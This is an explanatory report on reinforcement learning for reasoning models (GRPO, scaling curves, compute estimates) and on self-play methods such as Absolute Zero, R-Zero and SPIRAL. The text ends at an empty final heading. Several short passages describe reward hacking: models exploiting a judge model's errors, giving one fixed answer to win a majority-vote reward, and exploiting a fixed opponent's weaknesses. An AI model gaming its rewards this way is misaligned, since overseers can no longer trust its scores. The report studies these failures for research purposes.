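Reasoning training varies in amount and method, but the comparisons so far only separate models that have it from models that don't. Its contribution to efficiency therefore depends on how scores change with more reinforcement learning and how much the methods improve. Researchers have measured both in training experiments, mostly on mathematics problems.

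### One training step

DeepSeek made its R1-Zero model by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of V3, without first training it on examples of reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each step works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program checks every answer against a known solution or a set of tests.
3. The program compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the other answers to the same question. This gives the answer's advantage, A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.
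4. The training algorithm changes the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

As a small example, suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight were correct or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. DeepSeek also rewards answers for using the required format, but if all eight do so, each reward rises by the same amount and the advantages stay the same.

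A few answers are a small sample, so the algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), limits how far one step can move the model. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO maximises the average over all answers of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, for example, raising a correct answer's probability by more than 20 percent brings no further benefit. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

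DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge answers to the reasoning tasks, because a model can learn to exploit a judge's errors. It did use one to judge helpfulness when training the later R1 model. In one test, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

### What DeepSeek gained and what it cost

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, generating about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking a majority vote among several answers raised the final score to 86.7 percent.

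The R1-Zero run used 512 of Nvidia's H800 processors for about 198 hours. DeepSeek puts this at 101,000 processor-hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1 took another 46,000 hours, including the preparation of training examples, which brought the total for both models to $294,000. These figures exclude the base model and DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a smaller model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute.

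The rise from 15.6 percent exaggerates the benefit, because a base model has had no post-training at all. V3 with its ordinary post-training already scored 39.2 percent. Comparing V3 with R1 also shows where the gains were largest:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
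| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice test) | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

Converting these scores to compute gives very different results depending on the starting point. Going from 15.6 to 77.9 percent adds 2.95 to the log-odds, while going from 39.2 to 79.8 adds 1.81. If a tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds 1.1, as in the earlier illustration, the first gain is equivalent to about 480× more compute and the second to about 44×. Even the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1's post-training also included ordinary fine-tuning and V3 had already learned partly from an earlier reasoning model. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, so part of its improvement requires more compute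 at each use.

### A curve with a ceiling

DeepSeek reports one recipe at one scale. Khatri and colleagues compared many recipes, using more than 400,000 processor-hours on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They held back another 1,000 problems and, every 100 steps, measured how often the model solved them. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

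R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, and R_max is the ceiling that the score approaches as the compute C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. A better method can raise the ceiling, or approach the same ceiling with less compute through a lower C_mid or a higher B.

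These improvements affect efficiency very differently. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent and has a ceiling of 52 percent, with C_mid at 1,000 processor-hours and B equal to 1. The table shows how much compute the model needs to reach various scores, and how that changes if a new method halves C_mid or raises the ceiling to 61 percent. The two ceilings come from one of the experiments, and the other numbers are illustrative.

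| Target score | Original method | With C_mid halved | With a ceiling of 61 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1,000 hours | 500 | 640 |
| 45% | 3,600 | 1,800 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 15,000 | 7,500 | 2,700 |
| 51.5% | 63,000 | 31,500 | 3,300 |
| 55% | Never | Never | 5,800 |

Faster learning halves the compute needed for any score the original method could reach, but it doesn't raise the maximum score. A higher ceiling reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.6 at a score of 36 percent, but by a factor of 19 at 51.5 percent. Above 52 percent the gain has no finite value, because the original method would not reach those scores with any amount of compute. A developer already using 63,000 hours of compute would gain only a quarter of a percentage point from faster learning, but about nine points from the higher ceiling.

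The measured pace of progress in reinforcement learning can therefore take almost any value, depending on how close the target is to the old method's ceiling. Erdil and Besiroglu found the same pattern in image recognition, where the halving time was far shorter for the hardest target. Faster learning mostly helps developers catch up with the frontier, which a higher ceiling can advance.

### Which choices raise the ceiling

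Khatri and colleagues began with a basic recipe similar to GRPO and changed one thing at a time. In the table, the loss function is the formula that turns advantages into changes to the model. CISPO and DAPO are two versions of it.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on the speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO instead of DAPO | Much higher | Faster |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 | No improvement |
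| Updating the model while it is still writing answers | About the same | Much faster |
| Other ways of scaling the advantages | About the same | About the same |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| More questions in each step | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Passed the smaller model with a sixth of the compute |

The precision fix addresses a small technical fault that can matter a lot. Developers use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. GRPO divides one probability by the other, so these differences distort the training signal. The fix reduces the mismatch by using more precise arithmetic in the last layer.

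Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and restored the old version of each component, one at a time. Most of these variants reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it helped a larger one. Replacing CISPO with DAPO left the ceiling about the same but lowered the exponent B from 2.01 to 1.77.

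Several components therefore seem to solve overlapping problems, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the parts of a transformer. The rest of the recipe can therefore also affect whether a change raises the ceiling or only speeds up learning. Khatri and colleagues invented none of the components, which suggests that developers in 2025 could still gain a lot by combining known methods well. This supports the view that a young technique has easy improvements left, but it doesn't show how many.

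Some of these gains may save time without reducing the number of operations, like the hardware tuning that Byrnes discusses. For example, updating the model while it writes answers is faster mainly because it leaves fewer processors idle.

The ceiling also applies only to a given model and set of problems. In these experiments, more compute meant repeating the same problems, so the levelling-off could come partly from running out of new material. The held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, scores on the held-back problems kept improving after scores on outside tests had stopped, so efficiency measured on problems similar to the training set can overstate general progress.

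### How far the curves can predict

In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 processor-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half, and it closely predicted the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 hours and predicted results up to 45,000. From three repeats of a shorter run, they estimated the error in the ceiling at about 0.02, much less than the difference between 0.52 and 0.61.

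This lets researchers use the curve to compare recipes and drop poor ones early. Some methods that look best in short runs fall behind in longer ones, so a researcher who compared only short-run scores could pick the wrong method. But the successful predictions covered only a two- or threefold increase in compute, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their pre-training results by five orders of magnitude.

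*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions whether most researchers need the S-curve at all. The ceiling usually appears only late in training, after far more compute than most of them can afford. Several other papers from 2026 therefore use a simpler law, in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin × log(C/C_ref)

On average, both laws account for more than 99 percent of the variation in the data used to fit them. They also predict mathematics scores well at up to about twice that compute. Their predictions for coding and planning are less reliable because training on those tasks is noisier.

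The two laws make very different long-range predictions. On an S-curve with B equal to 1, going from a quarter to three quarters of the total gain takes nine times the compute. A straight line through those two points, on a logarithmic compute scale, stays close to the curve at first. At twice the compute of the three-quarters point, the S-curve predicts 86 percent of the total gain and the line 91 percent. If the total gain is 41 points, as in the example above, the difference is about two points, no bigger than the error in Khatri and colleagues' ceiling. At nine times the compute of the three-quarters point, the S-curve predicts 96 percent and the line an impossible 125 percent. A good fit over a twofold range is therefore very little evidence about whether further training will keep producing gains.

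Another open question is whether reasoning training becomes more efficient with scale, as Epoch AI suggests. Gundlach and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their experiments but said it might do so, citing Tillman's Forethought essay on scale-dependent algorithms. Tillman thinks this is rather likely. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, and the performance of small models appears to level off far below that of large ones.

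The arithmetic of group scoring supports the first point. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 answers will contain a success, compared with 81 percent for a better base model that solves it once in ten. The better model therefore gets a useful signal about 50 times as often from the same number of answers. This could also help explain why Khatri and colleagues' larger model overtook the smaller one so quickly, though the two also differed in design and pre-training.

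Tillman's essay contains no new experiment, and he finds no conclusive evidence. He notes that nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. Such an experiment would be hard to design because reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training, each with its own choices, and because its main benefit may be on unfamiliar tasks, which have no agreed measure.

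### What another tenfold increase buys

Ord bases his estimate that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning is worth only 100 times more inference compute on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, and explains how he read them in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (revised November 2025). In one chart, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent. In the other, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The second slope is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. A later chart for o3 shows a similar slope, where the score rose from 26 to 88 percent over four orders of magnitude.

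The revision partly answers Epoch AI's objection that the charts had no numbers on their horizontal axes. Ord found a version marked with relative compute, which confirms that each chart covers a hundredfold range. The evidence is still only a few curves from one company, all on versions of one mathematics test.

To compare reinforcement learning with pre-training, Ord treats 1,000 times more inference compute as equivalent to 100 times more pre-training compute. A million times more reinforcement learning compute would then be equivalent to a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, roughly the step from one main GPT generation to the next. By the same conversion, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is equivalent to about 2.2 times more pre-training compute.

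That was worthwhile when reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute. The table shows three successive tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, with pre-training compute fixed at 1. The last column divides the value of each increase by the growth in total training compute.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total | Value at Ord's rate | Efficiency gain |
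|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | From 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09× | 2.2× | 2.0× |
| From 0.1 to 1 | From 1.1 to 2 | 1.8× | 2.2× | 1.2× |
| From 1 to 10 | From 2 to 11 | 5.5× | 2.2× | 0.4× |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning doubles training efficiency, the second adds little, and by the third the developer would do better to put more compute into pre-training. Changing the exchange rate between inference and pre-training compute hardly affects this. If ten times more inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training, the range given earlier, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would be worth 1.7 to 3.2 times more pre-training, and the third would still be a poor use of compute.

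This calculation assumes that developers keep the same methods and only increase compute. Khatri and colleagues show that better recipes can raise scores at the same compute, and such improvements could continue even after the compute budget stops growing. Ord's argument is therefore a better guide to the returns from scaling a known recipe than from research on new ones.

One reader objected that Ord's comparison misses the main purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the level at which longer reasoning stops helping. The reader asked whether Grok 4 without this training could match the finished model if it had 100 times more inference compute. Ord replied that most of the benefit still depends on longer reasoning, so reinforcement learning does not replace spending on inference.

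The reader expected the next thousandfold increase to help at least as much as the last one, because it would let models do longer and more valuable tasks. Ord doubted that ordinary customers would pay for the extra inference. Many pay about $1 a day, and he thought $10 was near the limit for most of them. This disagreement is mainly about revenue, which affects whether developers can afford larger training runs.

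### How quickly the compute grew

The compute used for reinforcement learning grew very fast from a small base. Besides OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3, Khatri and colleagues cite a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every few months and would catch up with the largest training runs overall by about 2026.

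A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. These companies publish few figures on reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say when each reached it.

After that point, reinforcement learning cannot keep growing faster than the total budget for long. If training budgets grow 4.5-fold a year, as assumed earlier, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months rather than a few. Ord first wrote that developers might manage a further tenfold increase at low cost, and later changed this to 10 or 100 times.

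Part of the improvement since 2024 may therefore come from a temporary surge in reinforcement learning compute. Studies that count only pre-training compute would record this as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, because scores rose while the compute they counted did not. The apparent gains would slow once reinforcement learning made up a large share of training compute, even if research on better methods continued at the same pace.

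### How much a model can learn from a right or wrong answer

Ord gives a possible reason for the poor scaling in an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from Oxford Martin AIGI, an AI governance research initiative at Oxford. In pre-training, the model learns from every token. A token chosen from about 100,000 carries at most 16 or 17 bits of information, but much of the text is predictable, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

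In reinforcement learning, a check that returns only right or wrong provides at most one bit of information for the whole answer. If the answer is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For software tasks that take a million tokens, the information per token would be about 3 million times less than in pre-training.

One bit is the maximum, which the model gets only when it succeeds half the time. For a success rate p, the expected information is

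−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 25 percent, as in the example group of eight, this is 0.81 bits. At 1 percent it is only 0.08, because almost every attempt fails, as expected. Choosing problems of the right difficulty is therefore one way to get more from the same compute. Khatri and colleagues did this by permanently removing problems that the model solved at least 90 percent of the time.

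Ord warns that these figures are upper limits, not measurements of what models learn. Developers can also give partial credit, and knowing whether an answer was correct may be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless internet comment.

The 5.3 million answers that DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced in training could have provided at most 5.3 million bits about which ones were correct. At 3 bits per token, that is as much information as 1.8 million tokens of ordinary text, or about fifteen books. Yet the training raised the model's AIME score by 62 points. Pre-training on fifteen more books would be very unlikely to do that, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a model improves.

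This argument also has a mathematical problem as an explanation for the shallow slope. Another reader pointed out to Ord that if reinforcement learning always needs 10,000 times more compute for the same information, its curve shifts sideways on a logarithmic scale but keeps the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if the training became less informative as it went on.

Longer answers could have that effect. If their length grew in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times more compute would allow only ten times as many steps. Each improvement would then take twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as it would if length stayed constant. But Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs three times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training, so longer answers could explain only part of the gap.

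Ord's best guess is that the low information rate of reinforcement learning limits the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose to test, whereas reinforcement learning improves the skills developers select. DeepSeek's results partly fit this pattern, with large gains in mathematics and competitive programming and small gains in general knowledge.

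### New ability or greater reliability

Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model has already managed to produce. Researchers therefore disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, and with independent attempts,

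pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The average over many problems can favour different models depending on k. The table shows an invented test with two problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the first problem in one attempt | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of solving the second problem in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 47.5% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

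The trained model looks three times as good when each model gets one attempt. With 256 attempts each, the original model does better, because the trained model became reliable on the first problem but lost a rare solution to the second. Based on comparisons like this, Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

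Results at high values of k need careful interpretation, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the model could do the reasoning. This matters less for programming problems with thorough tests, which a random program is very unlikely to pass.

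By contrast, ProRL, a 2025 project, provides evidence that longer reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. As Khatri and colleagues summarise it, its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 processor-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. They reported that the training uncovered solution strategies beyond those of the base model, and that the small model rivalled larger ones on some benchmarks. Keeping such a long run stable required periodic resets and other measures. On this view, shorter experiments may find no new abilities because they stop too soon.

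Longer training could plausibly have this effect even though each step only reinforces existing successes. For example, a model might almost never solve a hard problem because it rarely checks its work. Training on easier problems can teach it to check more often, which raises its chance of solving the hard one until it succeeds and training can reinforce that success. Words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in R1-Zero's answers during training, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. The base model could already write those words, and DeepSeek did not report how many problems the base model would have solved with many more attempts.

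Khatri and colleagues trained for 3.5 times as many steps as ProRL, but they measured the average success rate, which cannot settle the question either. Raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 could mean the model learned to solve new problems or that it solved familiar ones more consistently. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare each ceiling with the base model's pass@k on problems that are hard to guess.

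Greater reliability would still be an efficiency gain. If a base model needs 50 attempts to find a solution and the trained model needs only one attempt of the same length, the training saves 98 percent of the inference compute. The gain matters even more when no program can pick out the correct attempt. But these gains end once the trained model reliably solves everything the base model could solve occasionally, and further progress then requires a better base model. If long training does add abilities, that limit does not apply, and the supply of suitable problems, including those that models produce for themselves, becomes more important.

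## Experiments with self-play

Self-play, in which a model creates its own problems or opponents, could supply the problems that long training runs need. It has produced superhuman play in board games, and researchers have more recently applied it to language models.

### Why self-play works in board games

DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned from databases of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go purely by playing against itself, as the book *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. Silver, Hubert and colleagues then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

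For each position, AlphaZero's neural network gives p, a probability for each move, and v, a prediction of the result. Before each move, a search simulates many continuations and produces improved move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

along with a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term brings the prediction closer to the actual result, and the other term brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search.

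The rules always determine the winner, so every game can be graded reliably. The program plays against itself, so its opponent is never much too weak or too strong. The search also tends to find better moves than the network would alone, so the network can learn from better play than its own.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of their 100 games. It used 5,000 processors to generate the training games and 64 newer ones to train the network, so an efficiency estimate that counted only the 64 would leave out most of the computation.

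Language tasks lack these conditions. Even in mathematics, a newly invented question has no known answer to check against. A model that writes its own questions can also make them trivial, impossible or all alike, whereas a chess program playing itself always faces an equally strong opponent. Researchers therefore have to supply a way to check the answers and a reward that keeps the questions useful.

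### One model that sets and solves the tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used short computer programs, because a computer can run them to find the right answer. Each training round works as follows:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a Python program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system keeps the task only if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output both times.
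3. The system hides part of the task. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. The model tries the task several times, and Python checks the answers.
5. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. The task itself earns 1 minus the success rate, or nothing if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.
6. Both rewards update the same model, so it learns to set tasks as well as solve them.

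Zhao and colleagues started the process with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say that the model could have started without it.

In one task, the model wrote a program that takes a list of numbers and a target. The program computes the list's running totals, looks for one that exceeds an earlier total by the target, and returns the earlier total. It returned 1 for a hidden input, and the model then had to find an input that would give the same output. The model tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After more failures, it tried [2, −1, 1] with the same target. The totals are 2, 1 and 2, and the last exceeds the one before it by 1, so the program returns 1. This was not the original input, but the answer counted as correct because it gave the right output.

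If the model solved such a task in two of eight attempts, the task would earn 0.75. A task solved once would earn 0.875, which seems to favour extremely hard tasks, but a task that hard will often produce no success at all and earn nothing. If the true chance of success is p and the model makes n attempts, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

With eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 26 percent.

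### Comparison with human-written problems

The main experiments used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, one general and one specialised in programming. The table compares them with models that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems.

| Model | Starting point | Human-written problems | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
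| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| PRIME-Zero | Coder | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Absolute Zero | General | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | General | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1-12k | Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Coder, no further training | | | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
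| General, no further training | | | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Instruct (Alibaba's own post-training) | | | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat the previous leader overall, 50.4 to 48.6, but the two were trained from different starting models. Self-play that started from the general model reached only 46.8, below the best model trained on human-written problems and almost level with Alibaba's ordinary post-trained version. Self-play had a clear lead when it started from the programming model. These results show that self-play can replace tens of thousands of human-written problems at this scale, but not that it is consistently better.

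Self-play training on programs also raised mathematics scores, by 15.2 points when it started from the programming model and by 10.9 when it started from the general one. The six models trained on human-written code gained only 0.65 points on average, but four of them started from the Instruct version, which was already much better at mathematics. The two that started from the same programming model as the self-play run gained about 4 points. Self-play still improved mathematics much more, but its advantage was smaller than the 0.65-point average suggests.

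Learning to set good tasks contributed surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general model only to solve tasks, it still reached 45.4 and achieved 80 percent of the full improvement. Most of the benefit seems to have come from a large supply of checkable problems.

### Votes, games and deliberate bugs

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, dropped the program that checks the answers. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a is the share of answers that agree with this label, the Challenger's reward is

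1 − 2|a − ½|

minus a penalty for writing similar questions in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. To train the Solver, the system keeps only questions on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

Three rounds of self-play raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 42.6 to 49.1 (or 49.9 in the paper's main table). In that table, the score rose only to 45.0 when the Challenger was not trained to write questions, so this training mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. The gain on general reasoning tests is less certain, because it is 7.5 points in the abstract but 4.8 in the results table.

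*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a method closer to AlphaZero's. Its model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, with the winner determined by the rules. Training only on games raised the 4-billion-parameter version's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0 to 44.5. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a model eight times its size reached 39.7.

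A stronger opponent helped only if it kept improving. Against a fixed Google model, the model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5 percent while its reasoning gains levelled off, probably because it had found weaknesses to exploit. In self-play, the win rate stayed near 50 percent. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model worse, which is evidence that rewards alone did not produce the gains.

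In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to real software. Their 32-billion-parameter model first breaks a project by removing code or undoing past changes, then weakens the project's tests so that they miss the bug. It then has to repair the project, guided only by the parts removed from the tests. The reward for creating a bug is −1 if the bug fails validation, −0.8 if the model always or never repairs it, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the share of successful repairs.

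This training added 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on the same projects with the same settings, but gave it human-written problem descriptions and tests. The self-play model scored higher throughout training. Of these studies, this one gives the clearest evidence that a model can learn more from tasks it makes than from human-made ones.

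Here too, fine-tuning the difficulty did little, and rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well as the full formula. The variety of bugs mattered more. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for a bug, the model tended to edit a single line, such as by changing a starting value from 0 to 1, and learned less from repairing it. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs also worked less well than producing new ones.

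### Repeated questions

Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero stopped improving after a few rounds and then got worse. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) also reports that R-Zero's scores typically levelled off or fell back towards the starting model's after three rounds.

Li and colleagues blame a loss of variety that R-Zero's penalty cannot detect. The penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so the Challenger can avoid it by reusing a question from an earlier round or putting the same problem in different words. For example, one question might ask how many chickens and rabbits there are among 10 animals with 28 legs, and another how many motorcycles and cars there are among 10 vehicles with 28 wheels. The two questions share few words but need the same calculation.

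To fix this, they translate each question into a short program with the names removed and measure how similar the programs are. They also store past questions, penalise the Challenger for repeating them, and mix some of them into the Solver's training. With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 50.7 in mathematics after three rounds and 52.6 after five.

The gains shrank, however, from an average of 2.7 points a round over the first three rounds to just under 1 point a round over the next two. The average score on three general reasoning tests was 31.5 after three rounds and 31.4 after five, so the last two rounds improved only mathematics.

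| System | Source of the reward | Starting model | Gain in points | Where improvement stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Running the program | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 10.2 on code and maths | 3B version levelled off at about 200 steps on tasks like its own; 7B and 14B were still improving |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | Qwen3, 4B | 6.5 on maths | After three rounds |
| SPIRAL | Rules of the game | Qwen3, 4B | 10.5 on eight reasoning tests | Training ended at 400 steps, a length chosen from when results converged |
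| Self-play SWE-RL | Software tests | Code World Model, 32B | 10.4 and 7.8 on software repair | Steady improvement throughout the run |
| R-Diverse | Majority vote, with penalties for repeated skills | Qwen3, 4B | 10.0 on maths | Still improving on maths after five rounds |

The gains in the table come from different tests, but Li and colleagues report mathematics scores for four of the methods applied to the same 4-billion-parameter model. The model started at 42.6 and reached 46.4 with Absolute Zero, 47.0 with SPIRAL, 49.1 with R-Zero and 52.6 with R-Diverse. These scores do not show which method was most efficient, because the amount of training differed.

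These runs are all very short compared with AlphaZero's 700,000 steps. R-Zero's best result came after 45 steps of Solver training. If self-play always stopped helping this early, it would provide a one-time gain, and only repeated improvements to the method could raise the pace of progress.

### Wrong labels and other ways to fail

A more basic problem with majority voting is that it can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but four of the Solver's ten answers are 12, three are 15 and the rest are scattered. R-Zero labels the question with 12 and keeps it because four answers agree. Under the group scoring described earlier, each answer of 12 then has an advantage of 1.22 and each correct answer has one of −0.82, so training makes the mistake more likely. This problem is especially serious for R-Zero because it favors questions on which the Solver's answers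 often differ, and on those the most common answer is less reliable.

A model can also earn the reward for majority agreement without solving anything. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models learned to ignore the question and give the same answer every time. Such answers always agree, so they earn the full reward. R-Zero's filter would reject a question with unanimous answers, but it cannot detect a mistake that the Solver makes only half the time.

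Training can fail even when rewards are reliable. In SPIRAL's games, one side may have an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. When Liu and colleagues did not correct for this, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average on the reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 percent. They fixed the problem by subtracting the average result for that side of that game from each result. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the first player wins 70 percent of games and loses the rest, the first player's average is 0.4, so a win counts as 0.6. The second player's average is −0.4, so a win counts as 1.4.

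The task setter may also learn to exploit its reward. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to this exploitation. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticises R-Zero's reward for measuring only how confused the Solver is. A badly worded question can confuse the Solver without teaching it anything.

### Dependence on the starting model

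Self-play has improved some models much more than others. Absolute Zero added 10.2 points to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen programming model but only 3.2 to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Training on human-written problems added 4.5 points to the same Llama model. SPIRAL added about 10 points to two Qwen models and 2 to a version of Llama that Meta had already post-trained. A model has to write valid tasks and solve some of them to learn from them, so a weak model gets little useful feedback.

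Larger models also gained more. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The two larger models started with nearly the same score, so room to improve does not explain the difference between them. The results fit the idea that reinforcement learning becomes more effective as models grow, but three models are too few to estimate how the compute-equivalent gain would change with scale.

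Wei and colleagues argue that self-play without outside material cannot teach a model anything beyond its existing knowledge and the rules of its environment. They point out that a person with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python, but not what real software projects contain. They therefore gave their model real projects to break and repair. *Dr. Zero* (2026) similarly lets a model use a search engine to write and answer questions, and *Agent0* gives a model other tools.

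*SWE-growth* (2026) instead adds a teacher model that also tries to repair the bugs. The system trains the bug writer to produce bugs the student can learn from. In one example, the student repaired a bug in two of four attempts both before and after this training, but the teacher's successes rose from one in four to four in four, which gave the student better repairs to learn from. After two rounds, the student solved 32.0 percent of SWE-bench Pro, 2.8 points more than with self-play alone. Because the teacher is stronger than the student, the method is partly distillation, and so the gain is partly catch-up progress.

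Two other projects extend self-play to tasks that are harder to check. *G-Zero* (2026) applies it to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a model that acts as a judge. A judge can make mistakes that the other models learn to exploit, as DeepSeek found. The evidence for transfer beyond mathematics and code therefore comes mostly from tests with definite answers, such as the multiple-choice questions on which SPIRAL improved.

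### What self-play costs

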